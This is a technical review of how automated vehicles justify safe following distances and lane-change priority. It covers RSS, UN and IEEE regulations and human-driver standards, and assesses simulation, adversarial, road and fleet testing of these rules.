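At 30 m/s, a follower that can guarantee braking at only 4 m/s² needs a gap of 60 metres if its leader can brake at 6 m/s², and 85 metres if the leader can brake at 9 m/s². Both gaps come from the same formula, but designers must choose which braking rate to assume for the leader. They can defend such a choice by proving that collisions are impossible under stated assumptions, showing that the rule agrees with traffic law, or comparing the car with a careful human driver.

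Proof is the strictest way to justify a rule, but it depends on its assumptions. Strauss and Mitsch prove that the RSS following rule is safe and, within the model, optimal. They use symbols rather than specific numbers, so their safety proof covers the 60-metre gap and the 85-metre gap equally. Traffic law rarely gives numbers for the duties it imposes. Many numbers can be drawn from human driving, but people drive differently, and most of the recorded lane changes that Pek and colleagues examined would have failed a worst-case test.

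The planner of Käfer and colleagues takes the minimum separation as an input, so the burden of justifying it falls on whoever supplies d^s.

### What traffic law requires of drivers

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that underlies much national traffic law, has a duty corresponding to each rule. Article 13 requires drivers to keep enough distance in case the vehicle in front suddenly slows or stops. Article 14 requires drivers who want to move sideways to first make sure that they will not endanger anyone behind, ahead or about to pass, given those road users' position, direction and speed. They must also signal.

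The gap required by the following-distance duty varies greatly depending on what "suddenly stops" means. If the leader might stop dead, for instance by hitting a stationary lorry, a follower at 30 m/s needs a gap as long as its whole stopping distance, which in the earlier examples is 75 metres with strong guaranteed brakes and 135 metres with weak ones. If the leader can only brake as hard as its tyres allow, 19 metres is enough with the strong brakes and 79 metres with the weak ones. RSS adopts the second reading, which doesn't cover pile-ups in fog, where cars stop by hitting one another rather than by braking.

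Article 14 supports the swap rule less completely, because it provides a legal basis for banning simultaneous swaps but not for choosing which car yields. It addresses each driver separately, so both drivers in the opening accident would have broken it. A court can blame both afterwards, but a planner has to determine beforehand which car moves. Fabiani and Grammatico favour the car returning from the overtaking lane. This fits the Convention's general duty to keep near the edge of the road, but the Convention doesn't turn that duty into a right of way, so the priority is the designers' own choice.

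These duties bind drivers, but since July 2022 an amendment to the Convention has allowed an automated driving system to satisfy the requirement for a driver if it complies with the applicable technical regulations and national law. The place to look for a number is therefore the vehicle regulations.

The original version of UN Regulation No. 157, as MarkLines reproduces it, covered automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h. For these speeds it sets a minimum time gap that rises from 1 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, where the gap is 26.7 metres. Under the earlier assumptions (a half-second response, acceleration of 2 m/s² and a leader that brakes at 8 m/s²), the safe distance at 60 km/h is 10.7 metres if the follower is guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s², and 30.2 metres if it is guaranteed to brake at only 4 m/s². The regulation's 26.7 metres is enough for any car guaranteed to brake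 at 4.4 m/s² or more.

A car with weaker brakes must stay farther back, because the regulation also requires it to avoid hitting a leader that brakes fully, unless the leader has just cut in. Above 60 km/h, the later version of the regulation applies the minimum distance of the country where the car is driving. These national distances are often rules of thumb. For example, German drivers learn to keep half their speedometer reading in metres, which is 54 metres at 108 km/h. That is more than enough for the follower with strong brakes but 25 metres too short for the one with weak brakes.

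A draft EU rule contained no numbers. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) quotes it as requiring the car to "leave sufficient space with the vehicle in front to avoid a collision". If another road user temporarily made this impossible, for example by cutting in, the car had to readjust. The draft had the same structure as RSS but left the distance for others to define.

### From fixed distances to a safety case

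In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two texts that share a technical basis but differ in legal force.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for domestic rules. The United States, China, Canada and others each decide whether and how to turn such a text into their own rules, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), by the US road-safety agency NHTSA, describes a procedure in which the World Forum establishes the regulation by vote, and a signatory that finds it cannot adopt the text must give its reasons in writing.

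UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it, but it is not yet in force. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, governments have until the end of January 2027 to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote.

Neither text prescribes a following distance. The law firm Sidley analysed the draft of the global regulation in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) and found general requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no quantitative performance limits. In place of fixed distances, the manufacturer has to provide:

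- a safety case, meaning a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk
- an audited safety management system for the vehicle's whole life, from development to use on the road
- test results from simulation, test tracks and real traffic, with evidence that the simulations are credible
- monitoring after the vehicles go on sale, with reports to the authorities.

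In a safety case for the gap rule, a manufacturer could claim that, on a dry, level motorway, its car never hits a vehicle ahead that brakes at up to 8 m/s². The argument would be the safe-distance proof. The evidence would include brake measurements with worn tyres and a full load, and records of the computer's response times. An authority could accept the whole proof and still reject the case if the manufacturer had measured the brakes only on new cars.

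This gives manufacturers more freedom than a table of distances would, and gives the authorities more to judge. In October 2026, the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, as well as assessment provisions that match no requirement (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). In the same month, Japan raised the problem of systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making. Such a system may have no written gap rule for the manufacturer to cite in its safety case. The manufacturer could still add a separate safety filter that enforces a distance, and then justify that distance.

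### Which human driver is the standard?

The new rules require the automated system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they apply this standard, and no approach is presumed better than another. A manufacturer may, for example, compare the car with a model of a reference driver or examine the car's behaviour directly.

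The guidance on avoidable collisions in Regulation No. 157 describes a reference driver who takes 0.4 seconds to assess a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then brakes at up to 7.6 m/s². At 30 m/s, this driver travels 34.5 metres before starting to brake, so the gap to a leader with equal brakes must be at least that long to avoid a collision. An automated car with a half-second response time could follow at 15 metres with the same margin. A manufacturer might therefore argue either that its car may follow more closely than a person or that it should keep the same distance as a person and be safer.

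It also matters which human driver the automated car is compared with. The Scottish Law Commission consulted on three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and the average driver, whom the car would have to outperform. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a car could beat it while driving worse than most sober, attentive people. Some respondents thought all three standards were too low.

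Crash statistics cannot easily show how the safety of automated cars compares with that of human drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. At an average of 30 miles per hour, an automated car would need to drive 30 million miles for even a rough comparison, and the count would have to restart after each change to its planning software.

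Evidence accumulates faster when events are more frequent. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American study of everyday driving. Each indicator's score was how often it would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 88 per cent and the time to collision 83 per cent. These results support having a gap rule, but they do not show at what distance driving becomes safe.

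### What other drivers might reasonably do

A worst-case calculation has to exclude some possibilities, or cars could not drive at all. IEEE 2846, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), therefore asks developers to consider what is "reasonably foreseeable". IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of road users who might jump sideways into the road at any moment. If a planner allowed for that everywhere, a car could hardly pass anyone.

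It lists the minimum assumptions that a safety model must make about other road users in a set of common scenarios. The quantities that need bounds include speed, acceleration and braking, both along the road and sideways, as well as heading, how fast the heading can change, and response time. Each part of the two rules depends on some of these:

| Decision | What needs a bound |
|---|---|
| Following a leader | the leader's hardest braking |
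| Entering a gap ahead of a follower | the follower's acceleration, response time and weakest braking |
| Driving beside another car | the other car's sideways speed and acceleration |

The standard identifies the quantities but does not set their values. A companion guide, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*, describes ways to find values for a given type of road and scenario, and a literature review (IEEE, 2022) collects published measurements of how road users move. In practice, the developer proposes the values and an authority may challenge them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise leave the RSS parameters to discussion with regulators. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles go further. According to their preamble on EUR-Lex, they set parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities must use.

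The 2022 edition remains the active standard, and IEEE (2022) lists one amendment, 2846a-2025.

Small changes in a bound have large effects on the safe distance. If a designer raises the leader's assumed maximum braking from 8 to 10 m/s², the safe distance at 30 m/s grows by 11 metres, from 19 to 30 metres for the follower with strong brakes and from 79 to 90 metres for the one with weak brakes. Researchers can measure how many cars brake harder than 8 m/s², but braking data alone cannot settle whether one such car in a hundred is rare enough to ignore, because that depends on how much risk is acceptable.

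### Uncertain brakes and changing roads

Bounds on the ego vehicle's braking are also hard to establish, because of the slopes, bends and changes in friction that Koopman and colleagues examined.

Friction matters most when it differs between the two cars. On a wet road that limits both cars to braking at 4 m/s², the safe distance at 30 m/s is 22.9 metres, only four metres more than when both can brake at 8 m/s². If the leader is still on dry road and the follower is on the wet stretch, the safe distance is 79.1 metres. A designer who has to cover every combination must therefore use the longer gap even on roads where both cars have the same grip.

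As a remedy, Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions a car may meet into many small sets, which they call micro operational design domains. Each set has its own bounds and proof. One set might require the 22.9-metre gap on a level, uniformly wet motorway, and another might require a much longer gap on a surface with patches of standing water. The proof still holds within each set, but it is uncertain whether the car has identified the right set and switches between sets in time.

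This shortens the gaps on most roads but leaves less margin if a car misjudges the surface. If it treats a patchy road as uniformly wet, it may follow at 23 metres where it needs 79. Classifying the surface will not help with a hidden patch of ice, and Koopman and colleagues accept that safety cannot be proved in that case.

### Causing a crash and being in one

A further limit of the RSS guarantee is that a car following the rules should never cause a crash but may still be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car boxed in on all sides, which cannot stop the cars around it from driving into it. They base their definition of responsibility on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The rules should agree with how people interpret that duty, permit normal driving in traffic, and be simple enough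 for someone to verify that a car obeys them.

Custom partly determines where reasonable care ends. RSS is meant to permit assertive driving and forbid aggressive driving. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) treats the line between them as social because it depends on what a society accepts. The same cut-in may be routine in one city and unacceptable in another, and RSS would account for this with different parameter values while its proof stayed the same.

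A manufacturer has an interest in a definition of safety based on blame, since it may have to pay for the crashes its cars cause, but a passenger is hurt just as badly when the other driver is at fault. For example, suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 m/s, with one car 19 metres ahead, the gap RSS requires, and another eight metres behind. The car in front brakes hard, and the automated car also brakes at 8 m/s². The driver behind reacts after one second and brakes equally hard, but hits the automated car half a second later at a relative speed of 8 m/s. Under RSS, the driver behind is to blame for following too closely.

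If the automated car had braked at only 3 m/s², the same driver would have stopped closing in with more than five metres to spare. But the automated car would have needed 119 metres ahead of it, instead of 19, to be sure that such gentle braking was enough, and RSS permits the longer gap but does not require it.

In response to the charge that their rules protect the wrong party, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that absolute safety is impossible in traffic, and that a car pursuing it would drive so defensively that it confused other drivers and blocked the road. They also expect the car to do more than avoid blame. It should compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes, and it must avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

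The reply is convincing against a demand that the car never be hit, but less convincing where extra protection would cause little inconvenience. On an almost empty road, a car with a tailgater could increase the gap ahead to 119 metres without delaying anyone else much, but a designer who measured safety only by blame would have no reason to program this. The standard of a competent and careful driver partly addresses this problem, because careful people leave more room ahead when someone is close behind.

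### How people share the burden

RSS gives the follower nearly all the responsibility for the gap between two cars in a lane. Real drivers often share it. When one driver merges, another already in the lane eases off to make room, and the merging driver speeds up a little to help.

Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, try to learn this division from traffic recordings. They define responsibility as how far a road user departs from what they wanted to do to keep everyone safe. Their model combines each driver's desired motion with a control barrier function, a condition that limits how fast a safety margin may shrink. If the desired motions would break the condition, the model finds the smallest weighted change that satisfies it.

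For two cars in a lane, suppose the condition requires the follower's braking x and the leader's extra acceleration y to add up to at least 3 m/s². Leaving out some smaller penalty terms, the model minimises

γ_F · x² + γ_L · y²

where each weight γ expresses how costly it is for that driver to change plans. With equal weights, each car contributes 1.5 m/s². If the leader's weight is twice the follower's, the follower brakes at 2 m/s² and the leader accelerates by 1. A higher weight therefore means less responsibility.

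No recording contains these weights, so Remy and colleagues train a neural network to estimate them. They calculate the motion those weights would produce and adjust the network until that motion matches what the drivers did. The network outputs a range of possible divisions for each scene because the same scene can turn out in more than one way. For example, when two cars converge on one gap, either may yield. Averaging the two outcomes would make both cars yield halfway, which drivers hardly ever do.

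On a public dataset of driving interactions, Remy and colleagues report that their model predicted the drivers' movements well. The responsibility it infers, however, depends on what it assumes each driver wanted. If it assumes everyone wants to hold their speed, a driver who slows for an exit appears to be making room for a neighbour. The model also describes what people do, including any habit of leaving the more cautious driver to do all the yielding. It could help a planner anticipate who will give way, but a designer who used it to decide who *should* give way would also need to argue that the habit is fair.

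### What a longer gap costs in road capacity

Every metre of separation takes up road that another vehicle could use. If all cars in a lane are ℓ metres long, drive at v metres per second and keep a bumper gap g, the number passing a point in an hour is

3,600 · v / (ℓ + g)

At 30 m/s with five-metre cars, a 19-metre gap allows about 4,500 vehicles an hour and a 79-metre gap about 1,300. The next table repeats the calculation at lower speeds, using the same safe-distance assumptions.

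| Speed | Follower sure of 8 m/s² | Follower sure of 4 m/s² | Two-second gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 3,100 per hour | 1,900 per hour | 1,400 per hour |
| 20 m/s | 4,000 per hour | 1,600 per hour | 1,600 per hour |
| 30 m/s | 4,500 per hour | 1,300 per hour | 1,700 per hour |

For cars with weak guaranteed brakes, lane capacity peaks at about 33 km/h. Above that speed, driving faster reduces capacity because the gap grows with the square of the speed. All these figures are upper limits that assume perfectly even spacing and no lane changes.

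A busy motorway lane with human drivers carries roughly 2,000 vehicles an hour. At 30 m/s, that would mean an average gap of 49 metres, which is too short for the weak-brake guarantee. A lane of automated cars that kept the 79-metre gap would carry about a third less traffic than now. With the 19-metre gap, it could carry more than twice as much as now.

The choice of parameters also affects congestion. If a manufacturer can raise its guaranteed braking from 4 to 5 m/s², the gap falls from 79 to 55 metres and the limit rises from 1,300 to 1,800 vehicles an hour, with no loss of safety under the model. If a regulator decides that leaders might brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the limit for cars with strong brakes falls from 4,500 to 3,100. Better brakes and measurements can offset the capacity lost to a larger margin, but someone has to decide how much of the improvement goes to safety and how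 much to traffic.

In mixed traffic, a long gap may also not last. If a human driver in a five-metre car moves into the middle of the 79 metres in front of an automated car, the automated car is left with a gap of 37 metres. If it drops back at 2 m/s relative to its new leader, it needs 21 seconds to restore the 79 metres. It never regains the full gap if other drivers cut in more often than every 21 seconds.

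## How are the rules tested, and what have the tests found?

A safety proof applies only to cars that brake, steer and communicate as its model assumes. The simplest simulations can't test those assumptions, because every car in them obeys the rules and drives exactly as planned. Tests with recorded human drivers, simulated attackers or real roads are more demanding, but they make it harder to tell how much of the result is due to the rules.

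### Simulations in which every car obeys

Fabiani and Grammatico tested their 2018 planner on the two conflicts their rules address and on two larger groups of cars. For cars that plan one after another, the total in the table is the number of turns multiplied by the average solving time.

| Situation | Cars | Turns | Average per turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars level, each signalling into the other's lane | 2 | 4 | 15.1 ms | 0.06 s |
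| A fast car behind a slower one | 2 | 4 | 14.6 ms | 0.06 s |
| Cars side by side on three lanes, with random target lanes | 6 | 18 | 56.3 ms | 1.0 s |
| A larger group | 9 | 27 | 69.2 ms | 1.9 s |

Nine cars can therefore finish planning within a three-second step if messages are instant, as they are in the model. If passing on the new plan added 0.1 seconds to each turn, the nine cars would need 4.6 seconds.

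In the main example from Käfer and colleagues, six cars drive on four lanes, and two of them have to merge out of a lane that is ending. The cars settled on a joint plan after two rounds, but the computation took 297 seconds on a laptop, or about 25 seconds per turn. The plan covers less than nine seconds of driving, so the software would have to run 34 times faster to compute it in the time it takes to drive it, and about a thousand times faster to finish within one 0.3-second step. Käfer and colleagues suggest reusing parts of each car's graph between turns instead of rebuilding it.

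The older planner is several hundred times faster per turn with six cars, but it plans four steps ahead instead of thirty. Neither result shows how the two methods would compare on the same problem.

Käfer and colleagues ran 100 random simulations, each with four cars on three lanes and no collision at the start. The total cost fell, which is good evidence that the solver works but little evidence about crashes. The solver rejects any plan that breaks a rule, so a violation in these simulations would point to a programming error rather than a weak rule.

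The simulated cars also move by the same equations that the planner uses, so a collision between two time steps would not appear in the results. A tester could find such collisions by running the finished plans in a second simulator with five-second lane changes and realistic brakes. That simulator would record a crash when the overtaking car hits the rear corner of the car it had been following.

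### Going through crash types on paper

The US road-safety agency NHTSA sorted the crashes in a 2004 national database into 37 pre-crash scenarios, which cover about 99.4 per cent of crashes involving light vehicles. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* works out who would be to blame in these scenarios under RSS. It aims to show that a person would assign blame the same way.

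In four of the scenarios, a car runs into a vehicle ahead that is speeding up, driving slowly, slowing down or stopped. Mobileye treats these as one case and blames the car behind, which either did not brake as required or braked too late. A car that changes lanes without leaving a safe distance is to blame, although the other driver should still brake moderately to avoid a crash. A car that drifts out of its lane is to blame for not stopping its sideways movement. By the same reasoning, both cars would share the blame for the opening accident, since neither stopped moving sideways.

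The exercise is useful for finding situations in which the rules produce no verdict or an absurd one. It is much weaker evidence that the verdicts are right, because the company that wrote the rules also decided what a reasonable person would think. A stronger test would be to give descriptions of real crashes to judges or insurers who did not know the RSS verdict.

Mobileye also concedes that when a car without priority enters a junction early enough for the other car to stop, RSS may put all the blame on the car with priority, whereas people would often blame both. Mobileye's standard for success allows this mismatch because it lets RSS blame the automated car too much, as long as RSS never clears that car when a person would blame it.

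The analysis leaves out scenarios with no second road user, such as a vehicle failure or a loss of control. It also does not specify response times or braking rates, so it cannot predict how often cars would crash. Mobileye says it believes that cars using RSS would be responsible for accidents a thousand times less often than human drivers, but none of the 37 cases is evidence for or against that figure.

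One of the few worked examples appears to be wrong. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, with a half-second delay and both acceleration and braking at 2 m/s², Mobileye gives a safe distance of about 15 metres, but the RSS formula gives 5.2 metres. Mobileye uses the 15-metre figure to argue that a worst-case rule would force cars to crawl past parked vehicles, so the apparent error also affects that argument.

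### Human drivers on record

Recordings of ordinary traffic show what gaps people leave. *The highD Dataset* (2018) contains more than 45,000 kilometres of driving on German motorways, taken from 16.5 hours of drone video. It includes the time gap between a car entering a lane and the car behind it. A regulator could use this to check how often people leave less than the one second that the UN regulations require behind an automated vehicle changing lanes.

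Such recordings contain too little driving to show which gaps are safe. At 100 km/h, 45,000 kilometres is about 450 hours of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per million hours, so the chance of finding one in the recordings is about one in 2,200. Researchers can count how often drivers break a rule, but they can hardly ever see what happens as a result.

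A high violation rate is therefore ambiguous. Drivers who failed the worst-case test of Pek and colleagues may have taken a real but small risk each time, or they may have seen that the driver behind was already slowing down.

Testers also use recordings to set up simulations. They usually reduce each recorded event to a few numbers they can vary, such as two speeds and a gap. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) examines this step for the three types of scenario in UN Regulation No. 157. It compares how the regulation's driver models perform on events as recorded and on simplified versions of them.

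An example shows why the two can differ. A car at 25 m/s cuts in 10 metres ahead of one at 30 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s² for its first two seconds in the lane. The simplified version keeps the speeds and the gap but leaves out the braking by the car that cuts in. The driver behind takes 1.15 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7.6 m/s², like the regulation's reference driver.

| Version of the cut-in | Gap the driver needs | Result at 10 m |
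|---|---|---|
| Simplified, constant speed | 7.4 m | no collision |
| As recorded, with braking | 14.6 m | collision |

A tester who used only the simplified version would conclude that a careful driver can avoid this crash, and would therefore fail an automated car that crashed this way.

Simulated human drivers can also behave unrealistically. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) trained a driver model from the literature separately on each of 3,279 human lane changes in fairly heavy motorway traffic, then tested each trained version in the same situation it had been trained on. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7 per cent of cases and kept unrealistic safety margins in the rest.

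The model did far worse than the recorded drivers it was supposed to imitate, who had all completed these lane changes. A planner that used it to predict the movements of nearby vehicles would predict the wrong gaps. The result covers only one model, but it is a reason to check simulated drivers against recordings before using them to judge a planner.

### Cars that try to cause a crash

Dangerous encounters are rare, so testers also create them. In *MARL-OT*, Liang and Zheng (2025) trained three simulated cars to surround the car under test, using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. Once one of these cars is in position, a fixed script takes over and makes it brake, cut in or overtake.

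The tests targeted two driving programs in the MetaDrive simulator. One keeps its distance using the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula mentioned earlier, and the other was trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a safety violation on the two road types closest to a motorway.

| Road | Lanes | Distance-keeping program | Learned program |
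|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 2 | 21.1% | 26.6% |
| Straight | 3 | 15.1% | 24.6% |
| Straight | 4 | 10.1% | 19.3% |
| Merge | 2 | 32.3% | 35.5% |
| Merge | 3 | 19.0% | 26.5% |
| Merge | 4 | 11.1% | 23.0% |

The distance-keeping program did better than the other program in all 21 combinations of road type (including junctions and roundabouts) and number of lanes. This is some evidence that an explicit gap rule helps, though the programs differ in other ways too. More lanes also helped, presumably because they gave the car more escape routes.

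The attackers caused the most violations when they worked together. On a straight four-lane road, they caused violations in 10.1 per cent of runs, compared with 5.2 per cent for attackers trained separately, 0.3 per cent for an evolutionary search and 0.1 per cent for random driving. Liang and Zheng report an improvement of up to 136.2 per cent over the separately trained attackers, a figure that comes from a T-junction. On the merging road, the two kinds of attacker performed almost the same (11.1 against 11.0 per cent), because merging creates conflicts without any coordination.

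A violation could be a crash or an abnormal manoeuvre, such as reversing in the lane or driving off the road to escape, so these percentages are not crash rates. More importantly, the tests do not establish whether the car could have avoided a crash. An attacker is scripted to brake or cut in once it is within 3.5 metres of the target. If that is the bumper gap, both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the attacker brakes at 8 m/s², a target that brakes equally hard after half a second still hits it at a relative speed of 4 m/s. Liang and Zheng describe cases in which the car responded promptly and still crashed.

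Five experienced testers rated a sample of the violations for realism, and the median rating was above 4 out of 5 for every road type. They gave low marks to a car that set off slowly and then stopped for no visible reason, and to another that seemed to block the target on purpose. In both cases, a script or constraint meant to make the attackers drive naturally caused the behavior.

### Which of these crashes could a careful driver have avoided?

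Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, use a method called CARS to decide whether a simulated crash should count against the driving system under test. They replay the attacker's exact movements with a reference driver in place of the system. If the reference driver avoids the collision, they attribute the crash to the system; otherwise, they do not count it as evidence against the system.

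Test results depend on which driver is used as the reference. If a car at 20 m/s enters the lane ahead of one at 30 m/s and holds its speed, a following driver who responds after 1.15 seconds and brakes at 7.6 m/s² needs a gap of 18.1 metres to avoid a collision. A driver who responds after half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 11.3 metres.

| Gap at the cut-in | Slower reference | Faster reference |
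|---|---|---|
| 25 m | avoids the crash | avoids the crash |
| 15 m | crashes | avoids the crash |
| 8 m | crashes | crashes |

At 15 metres, the driving system is at fault by one standard but not the other. Xiao and colleagues therefore use three references: a model from UN Regulation No. 157 that brakes gradually as the risk grows, a Japanese model of a careful driver, and RSS. They compare their attackers with three existing methods on city traffic from the nuScenes dataset. The last column gives the average share of time steps in which the attacker accelerated, braked or cornered beyond the limits for realistic driving.

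| Method | Avoidable, UN model | Avoidable, Japanese model | Avoidable, RSS | Unrealistic motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |

With the older methods, the UN reference driver would also have crashed in more than half of the cases. A developer reviewing STRIVE's crashes would spend most of the time on ones that even this careful driver could not have avoided. A raw crash count from such a test is therefore nearly useless for judging a gap rule.

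Of the crashes that CARS produced, 73.8 per cent were avoidable for all three references and 2.2 per cent for none. Whether the other 24 per cent were avoidable depends on which reference represents the careful driver. RSS avoids the most crashes, so a regulator who adopted it as the reference would hold the driving system responsible for more of them.

CARS's high share of avoidable crashes comes partly from how it chooses attackers. It rescores the surrounding cars at every step and switches to a more threatening one if that car keeps the top score for half a second. It also represents several possible manoeuvres at once. When Xiao and colleagues limited it to a single blurred forecast, the avoidable share fell from 88.7 to 45.2 per cent. The reward, as printed, favours approaching steadily and hitting the target. It has no term for avoidability, and the replay identifies the avoidable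 crashes afterwards. Steady approaches probably leave a careful driver more time to react than sudden ones.

Without further training, the same attackers caused crashes on Chinese motorways and at German roundabouts, of which 76.4 per cent and 57.5 per cent respectively were avoidable according to the UN model. The references can only brake along the original path, which explains part of the drop at roundabouts. This limit also matters on motorways. In the earlier example of a stationary obstacle, a car at 30 m/s needed 65 metres to brake but only 49 metres to swerve. At 55 metres, the replay would class the crash as unavoidable even though the car could have swerved into an empty lane beside it.

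Another weakness of the replay is that the attacker repeats its movements whatever the reference driver does. If the reference driver brakes early, a real attacker might change course or brake too. CARS also uses only one attacker at a time, so it would miss the coordinated blocking that Liang and Zheng found effective.

All of these crashes involved learned driving programs, not a planner that uses the gap and swap rules. Testers could use such a planner as the target instead. If its rules and numbers were sound, nearly all the remaining crashes should be ones that the reference driver could not avoid either.

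### Safe but stuck on the ramp

The tests described so far check whether a car crashes, but a car merging onto a motorway must also complete the merge. In *CARGO*, Teng, Li and Huang (2026) trained groups of connected cars to merge from a ramp into traffic that included simulated human drivers. During training, their method estimates how much each car contributes to the others' risk and applies larger corrections to the cars that contribute more. It scores unsafe behaviour and limits the expected total score, but has no hard rule that excludes an individual dangerous move.

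Teng and colleagues ran 300 test episodes at each of three traffic densities. An episode counts as a success only if every ramp vehicle merges and no vehicle crashes. Any episode that neither succeeded nor had a crash therefore ended with at least one vehicle still on the ramp.

| Traffic | Method | Success | Crash | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 4–6 vehicles | CARGO | 88.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
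| Medium, 6–8 vehicles | CARGO | 50.7% | 2.7% | 46.7% |
| High, 8–10 vehicles | CARGO | 31.0% | 4.7% | 64.3% |
| High, 8–10 vehicles | Safe-MAA2C, also learned | 18.0% | 10.7% | 71.3% |
| High, 8–10 vehicles | Conventional predictive planner | 18.7% | 45.0% | 36.3% |

CARGO had the highest success rate and the lowest crash rate of the eight methods at every traffic density. The improvement was substantial in dense traffic. In light traffic, CARGO had six crashes and the best alternative had seven, a reported reduction of 14 per cent.

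Even the best method crashed in about one in 21 dense-traffic episodes, on a road 520 metres long. That rate would be intolerable on a real motorway, but designers should expect it when a method treats safety as a penalty to keep low on average. In most of the other dense episodes, cars failed to merge because they never found a gap. Crash rate alone doesn't capture these failures, so a car that never left the ramp would be rated perfectly safe.

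When Teng and colleagues had every car make the same correction to make room, regardless of its part in the risk, the average speed in dense traffic fell from 22.0 to 13.9 m/s. Crashes rose slightly, from 4.7 to 6.7 per cent, and successful episodes fell from 31 to 13 per cent. The lower overall speed did not make up for failing to slow the car that most needed to slow down.

### RSS in a car on the road

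Dehler and colleagues timed how quickly their own system reacted when an object appeared in front of a simulated car, with 500 runs for each setting. In 99 per cent of the runs, the car reacted within 0.319 seconds with on-board planning and within 0.450 seconds with planning on a server. At 30 m/s, with strong brakes and the acceleration assumed earlier, these times give safe distances of 12.1 and 17.1 metres.

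However, RSS requires using the longest delay, and one response in a hundred exceeded the limit. Dehler and colleagues argue that this is acceptable. Their system runs ten times a second, so it exceeds the limit about once every ten seconds, and the next cycle is very likely to be on time if slow responses occur independently. But they also point out that dense traffic increases delays, so slow responses would cluster when gaps are short.

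The real car took longer to respond than the simulated one because its sensors and object detection added delay. Its on-board response time was 0.489 seconds, excluding a 0.3-second margin that the team added to provoke more alarms. This response time raises the safe distance from 12.1 to 18.6 metres, so a gap based on the simulated response time would have been about a third too short.

The team then made eight test drives on public roads in Ulm, during which a second car deliberately created dangerous situations. The table shows how often the situation became dangerous and how often it first passed through the "guarded" state, in which the car prepares to switch back to its on-board computer.

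| Sequence | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| Safe, guarded, safe again | 7 |
| Safe, guarded, dangerous | 6 |
| Safe, then dangerous at once | 4 |

In the seven cases in the first row, the car avoided an unnecessary switch. In the six below them, it had time to prepare. The last four show that a warning isn't always possible, because another vehicle can shorten the gap so abruptly that no intermediate state occurs. The drives show that a car can check the RSS distances in real traffic and act on them, but seventeen events are far too few to show whether doing so reduces crashes.

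### Why fleet crash rates cannot settle it

Driverless fleets such as Waymo's drive far enough to give meaningful crash rates. If a fleet crashes less often than human drivers on comparable roads, that is good evidence about the whole system, including its sensors, brakes, maps, software, choice of routes and the absence of drunk or tired drivers. But it can't be used to work out how much the following distance contributed, because every car in the fleet normally uses the same rules, so there are no cars without them to compare against.

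Comparing the fleet's crash rate before and after a rule change is not much better. If an operator lengthened the gap in the same month as it installed new cameras and started driving in a rainier city, the crash rate would reflect all three changes.

Detecting a change in the crash rate also takes a lot of driving. Suppose cars in a fleet run into the vehicle ahead once every 10 million kilometres, and a longer gap would halve that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard, the operator needs about 46 such crashes with the old gap and 23 with the new one. The fleet would have to drive about 460 million kilometres with each setting, with no other change to the software.

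A gap rule mainly prevents an automated car from hitting the vehicle ahead, not from being hit from behind, so the total number of crashes can stay the same even when the rule works. Counting only crashes in which the automated car hits the vehicle ahead would be a better measure of the rule, but it would miss any crashes in which the car is hit from behind because it braked hard.

Fleet data provides almost no evidence about the swap rule, which, as written, applies to two vehicles that share their plans. If one car in a hundred belonged to such a fleet and these cars were spread evenly through traffic, only one pair of neighbours in 10,000 would both be fleet cars, and very few of those pairs would have reason to trade lanes in the same second.

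An operator could learn more by giving a longer gap to a randomly chosen half of its cars and comparing how often each half brakes hard. The two halves would otherwise be the same on average, and hard braking is frequent enough to count within weeks. The operator would still have to show that less hard braking means fewer crashes. It could also replay recorded encounters with each gap, as Xiao and colleagues do with their reference drivers. This would need no extra driving, but the other road users in the recording would not react to the change.
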